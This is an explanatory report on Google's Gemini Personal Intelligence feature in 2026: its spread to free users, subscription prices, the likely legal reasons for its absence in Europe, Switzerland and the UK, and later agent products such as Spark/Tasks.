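Google did not mention Europe when it announced the AI Mode expansion, and the number of countries doesn't settle whether Europeans could use it. *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025) announced that AI Mode was available in more than 200 countries and territories by October 2025, including many in Europe. The EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are 32 countries. If AI Mode was still in about 205 places in May and Google left out all 32, Personal Intelligence would have reached about 173, which is hard to describe as "nearly 200".

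But AI Mode may have spread further by then. Google counted Gemini app users in 230 countries that month. If AI Mode had reached as many, leaving out the same 32 European countries would give 198, which closely matches the announcement. Google was still excluding those countries from the Gemini app version, so it probably excluded them from the AI Mode version too, but the announcement would also fit if it had included them.

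Google gave conflicting information about whether Personal Intelligence would be available in Nigeria. *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026), a guide from the African technology news site TechCabal, compared two pages that Google had published or updated on 19 May. On its blog, Google promised the free expansion to nearly 200 countries and territories, which TechCabal took to include Nigeria, but its subscription page still described Personal Intelligence as a US-only feature of AI Ultra. TechCabal told Nigerians to treat the feature as announced but unconfirmed, and to check whether AI Mode offered to connect their Gmail and Photos. However, the summary table at the end of the guide listed the expansion as excluding Nigeria.

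The subscription page is weak evidence that Nigerians were excluded, because it was out of date. Google had opened the AI Mode version to all American users two months earlier, and the Gemini app version to subscribers in most of the world in April. But Google did not name Nigeria on its blog either, so TechCabal's reading is based on the size of the number. The exclusion in TechCabal's table may come from the Gemini app, where Nigeria was still on Google's list of exceptions. It remains unclear whether Nigerians could use the feature in AI Mode.

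### What the subscriptions cost

Google changed its subscription plans at the same conference. The March prices for AI Pro and AI Ultra come from SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026), and the rest come from TechCabal. All prices are monthly and in US dollars.

| Plan | Before 19 May 2026 | From 19 May 2026 | Usage limits in the Gemini app from May |
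|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | $7.99 | $7.99 | Lower than AI Pro |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | $19.99 | The standard for comparison |
| AI Ultra, new lower tier | Did not exist | $100 | 5 times AI Pro |
| AI Ultra, upper tier | $249.99 | $200 | 20 times AI Pro |

The upper Ultra tier became $50 a month cheaper, but its storage fell from 30 to 20 terabytes. The new Ultra plan cost ¥14,500 a month in Japan.

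When Google made Personal Intelligence free, it added other benefits to its subscriptions rather than cutting the price of AI Plus or AI Pro. AI Pro subscribers in some countries got YouTube Premium Lite, a version of YouTube with few ads. Google values it at $8.99 a month, which is 45% of the price of AI Pro. This suggests that Google did not expect many people to pay for Personal Intelligence alone, though it has not published how many subscribers joined for the feature or left when it became free.

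### What paying users still get

Subscribers now pay for more use of the feature and better models to run it. In May, Google replaced the app's daily limits with an allowance that resets every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. More demanding prompts use more of the allowance. Searching a mailbox and reasoning about the results presumably uses more than answering a simple question, so free users who rely on Personal Intelligence may reach their limits sooner. Google does not say how it counts these requests.

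Free users also had the smallest context window in spring 2026, and since October they have not been able to choose which model answers them. These limits matter most for difficult requests, such as summarizing a month's emails. A free user may notice no difference with a request about a single hotel booking.

Google also gave subscribers related tools that draw on personal data. At I/O it announced plans to let AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers ask questions aloud about their Gmail inbox and dictate documents that include details from their mail and files. Both features were due in the summer. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that Spark, Google's AI agent, would run errands on the web and edit photos for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States.

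Some of these advantages were temporary. Google made personalized image generation free in the United States on 29 June, according to *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026). It did the same with its morning digest, Daily Brief, in September, after subscribers had had it for about 16 weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*). In November, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that free users in some places could have Gemini shop and call businesses for them. For features like these, a subscription mainly buys earlier access, and Google can test them on a smaller group first, as Woodward said it wanted to do with Personal Intelligence.

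### Why Google made it free

Google said it began with subscribers in order to learn. It has not explained in any detail why it then made the feature free, so the commercial reasons given here are inferences.

The most obvious reason to include free users is scale. In May, more than 900 million people a month used the Gemini app, up from 400 million a year earlier, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users, and Google said that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. A subscriber-only feature would have reached only a fraction of these people. The news site thekeyword.co concluded after the March launch that Google was putting adoption ahead of subscription revenue, as it had with Gemini in general.

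Neither figure measures how many people use Personal Intelligence. Both presumably include Europeans, who cannot turn the feature on. The Gemini app's users also include teenagers and people with work accounts, who cannot turn it on either. Google has not disclosed how many of the remaining users have connected their mail or photos.

#### The cost of a personal answer

Free users cost Google money without paying a subscription. Google does not publish what a personalized answer costs, so the price in this example is invented. Suppose that processing a million tokens of input costs Google 50 cents. The 30 emails in the earlier illustration came to 12,000 tokens, so including them in a request would cost 0.6 cents. Someone who made five such requests a day would make 150 in a month, which would cost Google 90 cents.

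A $7.99 subscription easily covers that cost, but for 100 million free users it would come to $90 million a month. Condensing the emails to 600 tokens first would cut this to $4.5 million. The real saving would be smaller, because these figures leave out the cost of searching, condensing and writing the answer. Context packing probably helps Google afford to offer the feature for free, as does skipping personalization for general questions.

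#### Advertising and training

Google can also recover the cost through advertising, at least in Search. In March, Fox called the connection between Personal Intelligence and ads "TBD" (to be determined), thekeyword.co reported. Fox added that private information would stay private but ads could be "contextually consistent". By October, Google had changed its privacy policy to let Search use connected mail and photos to personalize ads.

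The order of the releases fits this explanation. In the United States and abroad, Google completed the free release sooner in AI Mode, which is part of a business funded by advertising, than in the Gemini app, which has no ads. But the order also fits a simpler explanation. People have never had to pay to use Google Search, so a subscription requirement would have been more out of place there than in an app that already had paid tiers.

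More users also produce more training data. In its Search help pages, Google reserves the right to use data from connected apps to improve its services "for everyone", including by training generative models. A larger and more varied group of users could help Google reduce the mistakes it disclosed in January, especially in languages other than English, though Google does not say that it made the feature free for this reason.

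#### What rivals offered

Google also had a competitive reason to move quickly. On 26 March, nine days after the free launch in the United States, it introduced tools for importing memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini. Users could upload a file of old conversations, or ask the other assistant to summarize what it knew about them and paste the summary into Gemini. Personal data makes it harder to leave an assistant, because a new one has to learn the user's preferences again. Google was trying to remove that obstacle for people leaving its rivals, and Personal Intelligence gave them a reason to stay with Gemini.

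In March, thekeyword.co argued that no other major AI platform gave free users an assistant with access to such a broad range of personal data. Apple had repeatedly delayed a more personal version of Siri that would use information on the user's device, and thekeyword.co said a wide release might not come until late 2026. It described Microsoft's Copilot as drawing mainly on data from business accounts. This understates what Copilot could do, since it could already connect to Gmail and Google Drive.

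OpenAI and Meta also had comparable features. OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to Gmail and Google Calendar in August 2025, initially for paying subscribers. Meta announced in January 2025 that its free assistant would use information from people's Facebook and Instagram accounts to personalize recommendations in the United States and Canada. Meta's data covers people's social lives better than Google's, but it doesn't include emails such as hotel bookings and receipts.

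Rivals could already personalize answers from some of the same sources as Gemini, but they would find it harder to get users' years of Search and YouTube history. By making the feature free, Google could use that advantage with far more people than would have paid for it.

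## Why Europe, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were left out

Google appears never to have explained why it withheld Personal Intelligence from Europe. Android Authority reported no reason in April, and Google still gave none on its product page in late November.

In July, Google released its agent, Spark, in more than 160 countries but not in the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, and again did not explain the exclusions. TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* (2026) contrasted this silence with Apple's public claim that EU demands had kept its rebuilt Siri out of the EU.

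In early December Woodward was more encouraging about Tasks, the successor to Spark, than he had been about Personal Intelligence. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reported that Google had brought Tasks to 184 more markets outside Europe. Woodward wrote, "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next," but gave no date. Simons wrote that Europe was left out "ostensibly" because of privacy regulations, but cited no one at Google.

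Any legal explanation for the exclusions is therefore an inference, but readers can check it against the text of the law, the list of excluded places and the dates.

### What the Digital Markets Act restricts

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that puts duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest digital platforms. Most of these duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated. Google has had to comply in full since 7 March 2024.

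Article 5(2) is the part of the DMA most relevant to Personal Intelligence. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy authorities, interpret it in their draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (2025). Without a person's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. It also may not "cross-use" the data, which means using data from a designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse. The article also bans gatekeepers from using data from third parties' services for advertising, and from signing people in to more services in order to combine their data.

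The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists the designated services, which include only some of the sources that Personal Intelligence uses.

| Source or product | Designated? |
|---|---|
| Search history | Yes, as part of Google Search |
| YouTube History | Yes, as part of YouTube |
| Data saved in Maps and Shopping | Yes |
| Gmail, Calendar and Drive | No |
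| Google Photos | No |
| Gemini app | No |
| AI Mode | Not listed by name, but probably part of Google Search |

If the Gemini app used only Gmail and Photos, it would apparently not need consent under Article 5(2), because neither the app nor those two services are designated. Google seems to share this reading. According to its *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025), Google tells users on its European consent screens that services not listed there "are always linked" and that some services cannot be linked in Germany. The German restriction is probably due to commitments that Google gave the country's competition authority in 2023, which cover Gmail and other services outside the DMA list.

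Google could probably have offered most Europeans a version limited to mail and photos, but it withheld the whole feature in Europe. Elsewhere it has held back single parts. *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Google withheld the link between Photos and Gemini in Texas and Illinois because of state privacy laws.

Even a limited version might have raised questions under the DMA. To find restaurants near a hotel, Gemini would take the hotel's address from Gmail and look it up in Maps or Search. The ban on cross-use also covers data going into a designated service. The DMA exempts services that work closely together, such as a shop and its payment service, but only for data that is strictly necessary and that users would expect the service to use. This exemption might cover a hotel's address, but it would not cover years of viewing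 history.

### Whether one tap is enough

Google would need consent for Search and YouTube data, and it would first have to offer a less personalized but equivalent service to people who refuse. This looks easy, because the Gemini app already works without Personal Intelligence. In April 2025 the Commission decided in a case against Meta that if the personalized version is free, the alternative should in principle be free too. Gemini also meets that condition.

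Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Woodward said in January that the feature connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search "in a single tap", and Thurrott repeated the remark in April. The draft guidelines call for a separate opt-in for each purpose, but encourage companies to merge requests that share a purpose. If all four services are used to personalize answers, one tap could be valid consent for all of them, especially since Google lets users switch off each group of services separately.

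Training is a bigger problem because the draft guidelines treat personalizing content, personalizing ads and developing services as three distinct purposes. Outside Europe, Personal Intelligence requires Keep Activity, so people who use it also have to accept training. Under the draft, someone in Lyon should be able to accept personalized answers and refuse the training.

Google could reply that it trains on prompts and responses, which it gets from the conversation itself, and that Article 5(2) doesn't cover data a service collects directly from its user. But that argument holds only if the service uses no personal data from elsewhere, and a response about someone's holiday may contain an excerpt from their Search history.

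Google would probably have to reword the invitation too. It offered "Get started" and "Not now", but the draft guidelines require a clearly identifiable way to refuse that is as easy to use as the way to accept. After a refusal, a gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year, though it may if the person only dismissed the request. "Not now" could count as a refusal or a dismissal, so it is unclear whether the repeated invitations that Snyder described would have broken this rule in the EU.

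None of this would be technically hard for Google. Its European users can already accept, reject or customize the links between designated services, and Google's systems record and apply their choices. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* lists the provisions that Google's 2026 report concerned. Article 5(2) is not among them, so Google had apparently made no significant change to its European consent screens to prepare for Personal Intelligence.

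Google may have been waiting for the final guidelines. In March the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt them in the last quarter of the year, after considering responses to the draft. A consent screen that Google designed in April could have needed changing by the end of the year.

### What the GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers Gmail and Photos as well as the designated services, so Google could not avoid it by leaving out Search and YouTube.

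Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful ground for each use of personal data. One ground is consent, and another is that the company needs the data to perform a contract with the person. A third, "legitimate interests", allows a use that the company has good reason for, unless the person's own interests outweigh it. Gatekeepers can't rely on the last two for anything that Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act covers, but Google could try them for mail and photos. Someone who turns on Personal Intelligence has asked for a service that can't work without their mail.

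That argument is weaker for training, since Gemini can answer the question without training on the data. Consent may not be freely given, and so may be invalid, if a company requires people to accept a use of their data that the service doesn't need. Google might claim a legitimate interest instead. The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that developers can sometimes rely on this ground to train AI models, but each case has to be assessed individually.

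#### Sensitive data and other people

The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may use such data only under one of a few exceptions, which do not include legitimate interests. The most obvious exception is explicit consent.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these categories include data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. Weekly photos outside a clinic or a calendar full of church services would probably qualify. Since most accounts hold something of this kind, Google would probably need explicit consent from every European user. It could get that consent by asking a clearly worded question with "Yes" and "No" boxes, which the draft guidelines accept.

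Getting consent from people who write to Gemini users is much harder than getting it from the users themselves. Ana, who emailed her sibling about a biopsy, hasn't consented, and her sibling can't consent for her. The GDPR's exemption for what people do with their messages in private life covers the sibling but not Google.

A very strict reading would go too far, because it would also cast doubt on Gmail's search box, which finds Ana's message just as well and which European regulators have not banned. The objection is stronger against training and human review, which aren't needed for the answer.

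#### Impact assessments

A company must assess the risks in writing before it uses data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. This requirement covers large-scale use of health data and detailed profiling, so it almost certainly applies to Personal Intelligence. If the risk remains high despite safeguards, the company must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend that by six.

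Google has been delayed at this stage before. In June 2023 it postponed the European launch of Bard after its main EU privacy regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission, complained that the regulator had not seen an impact assessment. Bard arrived in the EU a month later. By the end of November, Personal Intelligence had been available to Americans for more than ten months.

The GDPR therefore doesn't clearly forbid Personal Intelligence. Google would need to get better consent, probably stop linking personalization to training, and have a defensible answer about people like Ana. It could do the first two by redesigning the feature for Europe, though it would lose some training data.

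### Opening Android to rival assistants

The Commission was also working on a different part of the DMA in 2026. Under Article 6(7), Google must give other companies the same access to features of Android that its own services have. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains how this applies to AI assistants. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
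| 27 January 2026 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| 27 April 2026 | It sends Google draft measures |
| 16 July 2026 | It adopts a binding decision |
| 1 February 2027 | Google must publish draft terms for certifying rival assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for most measures, which are due with Android 18 |
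| 1 August 2028 | Deadline for letting several assistants listen for their wake words at once |

The decision covers 11 Android features. Users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice or with the home button, and let it see the screen, act inside other apps and use the AI models stored on the phone. With the user's permission, it will also be able to work with Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps and YouTube through Android. In one of the Commission's examples, an assistant finds a flight number in someone's email when their partner asks about it in a message.

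Google must provide this access free of charge. When it adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time. For the five most sensitive features, Google may limit access to apps that meet objective privacy and security standards, and each application must be settled within four weeks. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), this certification scheme makes the final decision more flexible than the April draft and gives Google back some discretion. From January 2027, under a separate decision of the same day, Google must also share anonymized search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that offer search.

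These measures give Google a reason to hold back new assistant features in the EU, because it must share whatever it builds into Android there. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, went further in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), arguing that the easiest way for Google to treat its rivals equally would be to withdraw Gemini's integration with Android from the EU.

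The measures are a poor explanation, though, for leaving Europe, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of Personal Intelligence. The feature also works on the web and on iPhones, where Article 6(7) gives rivals no claim on Android. Google had also left the same three places out of its Search history experiment in March 2025, ten months before the Commission opened these proceedings, so the measures may have strengthened Google's reluctance but can't have started it.

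The EU's AI Act is an even weaker explanation for the exclusion. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which don't normally include an assistant that plans holidays. The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, but Google already has those duties because it offers its Gemini models in Europe, whether or not it launches Personal Intelligence there.

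### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Neither Switzerland nor the United Kingdom is in the EEA, and neither has to apply the DMA or the AI Act.

| Law | EU | Switzerland | United Kingdom | Applied to Google by March 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 5(2) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DMA, Android measures | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes | No, but has a similar law | No, but has a nearly identical law | Yes |
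| AI Act | Yes | No | No | Only its first provisions |

The GDPR best explains which places were left out. The United Kingdom kept it in domestic law after leaving the EU and has changed it only modestly since, so much the same doubts about bundled consent, health data and third parties arise there as in the EU. Switzerland brought its data protection law closer to the GDPR in a 2023 revision. Swiss law is more lenient in one important way, because private companies don't generally need a lawful ground for each use of data, but they do have to assess high-risk uses.

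British competition law is a less likely cause. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose tailored rules on the company. The designation included AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, and does not in itself restrict combining data. Switzerland has ordinary competition law but no equivalent of the DMA.

Gemini in Chrome makes the United Kingdom's exclusion harder to explain. Android Authority's *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users* (2026) reported that Google released the browser assistant to desktop users there on 14 July. According to T3's *UK users just got Google Gemini in Chrome*, it can use Calendar, Maps and Gmail to answer questions without the user leaving the page. It can also remember past conversations and tailor its answers to them, according to a passage quoted in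 Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Now Available in the UK*.

British law evidently doesn't stop Gemini from using a British user's mail. But British users still don't have Personal Intelligence, the newer arrangement in which the software selects the sources. The difference matters in privacy law because a person who turns on Personal Intelligence has to agree in advance to uses they can't foresee.

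### A shared review, caution or bargaining

Google may put features that use personal data through one review for all three places. The best evidence is its tools for importing memories and chats from other assistants. Sanglaji (2026) announced them on 26 March in *Make the switch*, and Google excluded the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to its help page, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. It did so even though Article 5(2) hardly applies to these tools, which don't combine data from Google's services.

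Google brought the tools to the United Kingdom on 29 April, only 34 days after Sanglaji's post. The same Google announcement, *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, also introduced Memories, the setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats. Memories arrived there more than eight months after its first release, although it too uses only what people tell Gemini.

A shared review explains why Switzerland and the United Kingdom so often wait with the EU. It also saves Google the cost of building and maintaining separate versions for two smaller markets. But a review alone doesn't explain a gap this long. Google first kept a feature of this kind from Europeans in March 2025, and a company of its size can finish an assessment in 20 months if it wants to. Some issue probably remained unresolved, and the link to training is a good candidate.

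The possible fines would give Google reason to be cautious. They can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue under the DMA and 4% under the GDPR. Based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, the maximum fines would be $35 billion and $14 billion. Regulators rarely come near these limits. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaking the DMA's Article 5(2), the rule most relevant here.

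Google was less careful with Gemini's Android integration. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) notes that Google launched the integration in the EU and dealt with regulators later, whereas Apple tried to reach an agreement before launching its new Siri. Google may have been more careful with Personal Intelligence because it involves far more sensitive data than a home button shortcut.

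The least supported explanation is that Google is withholding the feature to pressure lawmakers. Google does campaign against the Commission's enforcement of the DMA, but withholding the feature would put more pressure on lawmakers if they heard about it, and Google has barely mentioned it. In a 2026 letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, Google criticized DMA enforcement and a proposal to have browsers manage people's consent to personalized services, but did not mention Gemini or Personal Intelligence. Google may have raised the issue in private talks.

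The most likely explanation is that Google reviews such features for all three places together and that GDPR-style rules on consent and sensitive data are the main obstacle, with Article 5(2) an additional one in the EU. This doesn't explain why Nigeria was also left out.

### The argument over regulation and delay

The Commission presents its measures as a way to give Europeans more choice. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, said in July that the Android and search decisions would help smaller rivals "while protecting the user's privacy". Henna Virkkunen, its technology policy chief, hoped they would produce alternatives to Google AI services such as Gemini. Neither statement was about Personal Intelligence, and a decision about rivals' access doesn't determine whether Google's own use of people's mail is lawful.

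Consumer and privacy advocates defend the consent rules that Google would have to satisfy. BEUC (2025), the European consumers' organization, stressed in its response to the draft guidelines that the DMA requires companies to get consent for specific kinds of data processing. In October 2024, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems won a related case against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a social network may not use all the data it holds about a person for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type. The same reasoning could be a problem for a service that keeps decades of mail available in case it becomes useful, although Personal Intelligence is not advertising and context packing selects only some data for each answer.

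Google's public complaints about the Digital Markets Act concern other products. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act decision* that the Commission's approach "continues to break everyday products". He was referring to Search features such as live hotel prices, and to safety protections on Google Play. Wolters Kluwer's *Alphabet's Second DMA Compliance Workshop* reports that Google also complained at the workshop that it could not sustain so much compliance work while also innovating.

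Some outside critics think the rules also work against their own aims. ICLE, an American research centre that often opposes tighter competition rules, objected that the draft guidelines would lead to many more consent requests just as the Commission was trying to reduce cookie banners. The objection is fair for Personal Intelligence, because a screen with separate choices for four groups of services and three purposes could present twelve decisions, and many people would tap through without reading. A single tap that also gives consent to training is quicker, but Google learns less from it about what the person wanted.

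*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) argues that the EU is "regulating AI into insecurity" by forcing Android open. The worry is reasonable, because every assistant with access to a mailbox is another target for prompt injection. But the briefing dates from 9 April, before the Commission published its draft measures or adopted the certification scheme. By contrast, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls the draft "substantive and well-targeted" because it covers the access points that determine whether an assistant can work well on an Android phone.

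Critics of the rules can cite the absence of Personal Intelligence as evidence that Europeans are missing a useful product, while defenders can say Google is declining to offer it on terms that would let people refuse to have their data used for training. As long as Google gives no reason, neither side can show that the law was the cause.

### What Europeans have instead

Europeans can use the Gemini app with the same models and subscriptions as people elsewhere. TNW observed in September that they pay the same prices as other subscribers but don't get the feature Google was using to promote its plans. They do get some of the newer tools, including an image editor and voice features in Gmail, Docs and Keep.

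They also have a simpler form of personalization called Memories, which Google introduced in the EEA at about the same time as in the United Kingdom. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* called it a kind of precursor to Personal Intelligence and reported that the EEA would at first get a limited version. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* compared it to ChatGPT's memory.

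Memories is on by default in both places despite strict rules on consent. This is partly because Article 5(2) of the DMA doesn't cover data that a service gets only from its own conversations with the user, so Google doesn't need consent for Memories under that law. Google still needs a lawful ground under the GDPR, but that ground doesn't have to be consent.

A traveller in Madrid can therefore tell Gemini once that they like quiet hotels, or import that preference from ChatGPT, but Gemini won't infer it from old bookings in Gmail.

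As of early December 2026, Google had not announced a date for Personal Intelligence in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Woodward's hope of bringing Tasks to Europe is the most positive sign so far, because Tasks, an agent that books travel and makes purchases, raises many of the same questions about consent. But Google could release Tasks there without connecting it to people's photos and search history, and Woodward did not say whether "Europe" included Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

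## May to December 2026: what Google built on personal data

Tasks, the agent that Woodward hopes to bring to Europe, is the most ambitious of several products that Google built on Personal Intelligence in 2026. The first ones make things for the user to look at, such as a picture or a summary of the day. Later ones send messages, change calendars and spend money.

### Personalized images

In April Google released personalized image generation to subscribers in the United States, and on 29 June it made the feature free for eligible users there.

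The feature links Personal Intelligence and Google Photos to Nano Banana, Google's image generator. In Sharon's example, a user asks for "an illustration of me and my favorite things" without uploading a photo or listing the things. Gemini takes pictures of the user from Google Photos and infers their tastes from connected services, which can include Gmail, YouTube and Search. People in Texas and Illinois couldn't link Google Photos to Gemini, so it presumably couldn't use their photos from there.

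Many mistakes in these pictures are easy to spot. If Gemini adds golf clubs to a portrait of the parent who only goes to the course for their son, the parent can ask for another picture, and nobody else needs to see the first one.

### Daily Brief

On 19 May, at its I/O conference, Google introduced Daily Brief, a morning summary that grew out of an experiment called CC. Once a user opts in, Gemini searches Gmail for urgent news and Calendar for coming events. It ranks what it finds by the user's goals and suggests next steps. Users can adjust later briefs by giving items a thumbs up or down.

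US subscribers to all three plans began to get it that day, and free US users followed gradually from September. Gangwar called it "a useful feature in theory" and noted that users must connect Workspace and turn on Gemini's memory.

Someone who asks Gemini about a hotel has already told it what matters to them. A Daily Brief doesn't start with a question, so the software has to decide what is urgent, and missing information matters more. If the brief leaves out a school permission slip, a parent may not find out until the deadline has passed. Parents can avoid this by continuing to read their own mail, but then the brief saves them less time.

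### Gemini Spark

Google announced Gemini Spark at the same conference. Spark is an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans a job, uses tools to carry it out and adjusts the plan as it goes. It runs on Google's servers, so it can keep working after the user closes their laptop. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Google's explanation that Spark ran on "Gemini 3.5 Flash and Antigravity". Antigravity is the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Willison found this confusing because Google uses the same name for several programming products.

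As of August, Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* listed Personal Intelligence as one of Spark's sources, along with connected apps, past chats, the user's location and any websites the user was signed in to. Spark could also reply to and forward emails, accept invitations, cancel meetings and delete files in Drive.

Users could start a job themselves or have Spark start it at a set time or after an event. In one of Google's examples, Spark alerts a traveller to a flight delay and proposes a new itinerary. In another, it checks card statements every month for new or hidden subscription fees. Users could also write "skills", reusable instructions for a type of job such as booking travel.

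Google began connecting Spark to other companies' services on 1 July with Canva, Instacart and OpenTable, and added Dropbox and Zillow on 7 July, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Spark could then order groceries, reserve a table or arrange to view a flat.

At first, only AI Ultra subscribers in the United States could use Spark, and their plans cost at least $100 a month. In late July, Google extended it to AI Pro subscribers in the United States and AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). Within a week, it also announced Spark for AI Pro subscribers in Australia (Google, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Spark*).

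### Personal Intelligence in the car

On 20 October Google began to bring Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, the system that shows apps from an Android phone on a car's screen. According to Google's *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, more than 250 million compatible cars are on the road, though this figure counts vehicles rather than people who use Gemini in them.

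Drivers can't easily check an answer. Someone at a desk can look at the email behind it, but a driver who asks for directions to "my hotel" has to trust that Gemini found next week's booking and not last year's. In April, before Personal Intelligence came to Android Auto, Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026) mentioned complaints from Android Auto users that Gemini was too chatty and often wrong. Access to a driver's mail could help Gemini find the right address, but it would not fix errors about public facts, such as whether a shop is open.

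### Spark becomes Tasks, and becomes free

Google renamed Spark to Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). On 17 November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks was free in six countries. The free version runs on the cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which probably made it easier for Google to afford. By then the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

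Google also began to release more advanced features, starting in the United States. Gemini could phone businesses, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Users could also text it tasks or forward it emails.

Simons reported that Google opened Tasks in 184 more markets in early December, and that Woodward attributed the expansion to new Gemini models. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that this brought the total to 190 countries and that free users can schedule a job to run at most once a day.

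| Product | First users | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized images | US subscribers, April | Free in the US, 29 June |
| Daily Brief | US subscribers, 19 May | Free in the US, from September |
| Spark, later Tasks | US AI Ultra subscribers, after the May announcement | US AI Pro and most AI Ultra subscribers abroad, late July; free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, 17 November; free in 184 more markets, early December |

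When Google released these products abroad, it largely kept the geographic limits of April's expansion. In July it excluded Spark from the same places where Personal Intelligence was still unavailable, and the December release again left out Europe. But South Korea and Australia, which Google had excluded in April, were among the first six countries to get Tasks for free. It is unclear whether the December release included Nigeria, because Simons mentions only Europe as an exception.

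### One purchase, step by step

Woodward illustrated Tasks with household errands, as he had done with the tyre shop in January. One began with a surprise electricity bill of $389. Gemini went through earlier statements and concluded that the heat pump was switching on at around 4 p.m., when electricity cost most. Gemini was still giving an answer based on personal data, and if it had been wrong, Woodward would have inspected the heat pump unnecessarily.

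Gemini also bought a USB-C charger, a task that had an effect outside the conversation. The outline in the table comes from Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). The rules on browsing and signing in come from Google's August instructions for Spark and may have changed by November.

| Stage | What Gemini does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
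| Permission | Works with the connected apps and a web browser | Chooses the apps and allows browsing for this job |
| Budget | Works within a fixed limit | Can set a spending cap before the job starts |
| Choice | Compares chargers and asks about wattage and colour | Answers the questions |
| Sign-in | Uses a saved password if it has permission, or stops | Signs in where Gemini can't |
| Checkout | Finds a discount code, then pauses before "Buy" | Checks the order and approves it |
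| Afterwards | Puts the receipt and tracking details in Google Wallet | Checks what arrives |

How often the user must step in depends partly on which browser Gemini uses. In Chrome on the user's computer, Gemini can reach every site where the user is signed in and, with permission, use saved passwords, but the computer has to stay awake. Gemini can also use a remote browser on Google's servers, which keeps running when the computer is off. If a site asks for a password there, the job stops until the user takes control of the browser and signs in.

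Google told users never to type passwords or card details into the conversation with Spark, but to take control and enter them on the web page. Gemini paid for the charger through Google Pay. Google worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on a system that pays with a digital token instead of the card number. Buyers keep their card's usual protections.

In this example Gemini completed the order and saved Woodward $10 with the discount code. In other cases it leaves the final click to the user, Rijo reports. Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. Steele cites Amazon, which blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site, and United Airlines, which announced a policy to restrict AI agents. Google says it is working with major websites and security companies on access for assistants, but users can't tell in advance which shops will let Gemini complete an order.

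#### The minivan again

Woodward's 2019 Honda also came up again, this time with its engine warning light on. Woodward asked Gemini to book an early service appointment for Friday at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini found them on Google Maps, phoned both at once and waited on hold. It booked a time that suited Woodward's calendar and added the appointment, all in under five minutes. It told the dealerships straight away that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

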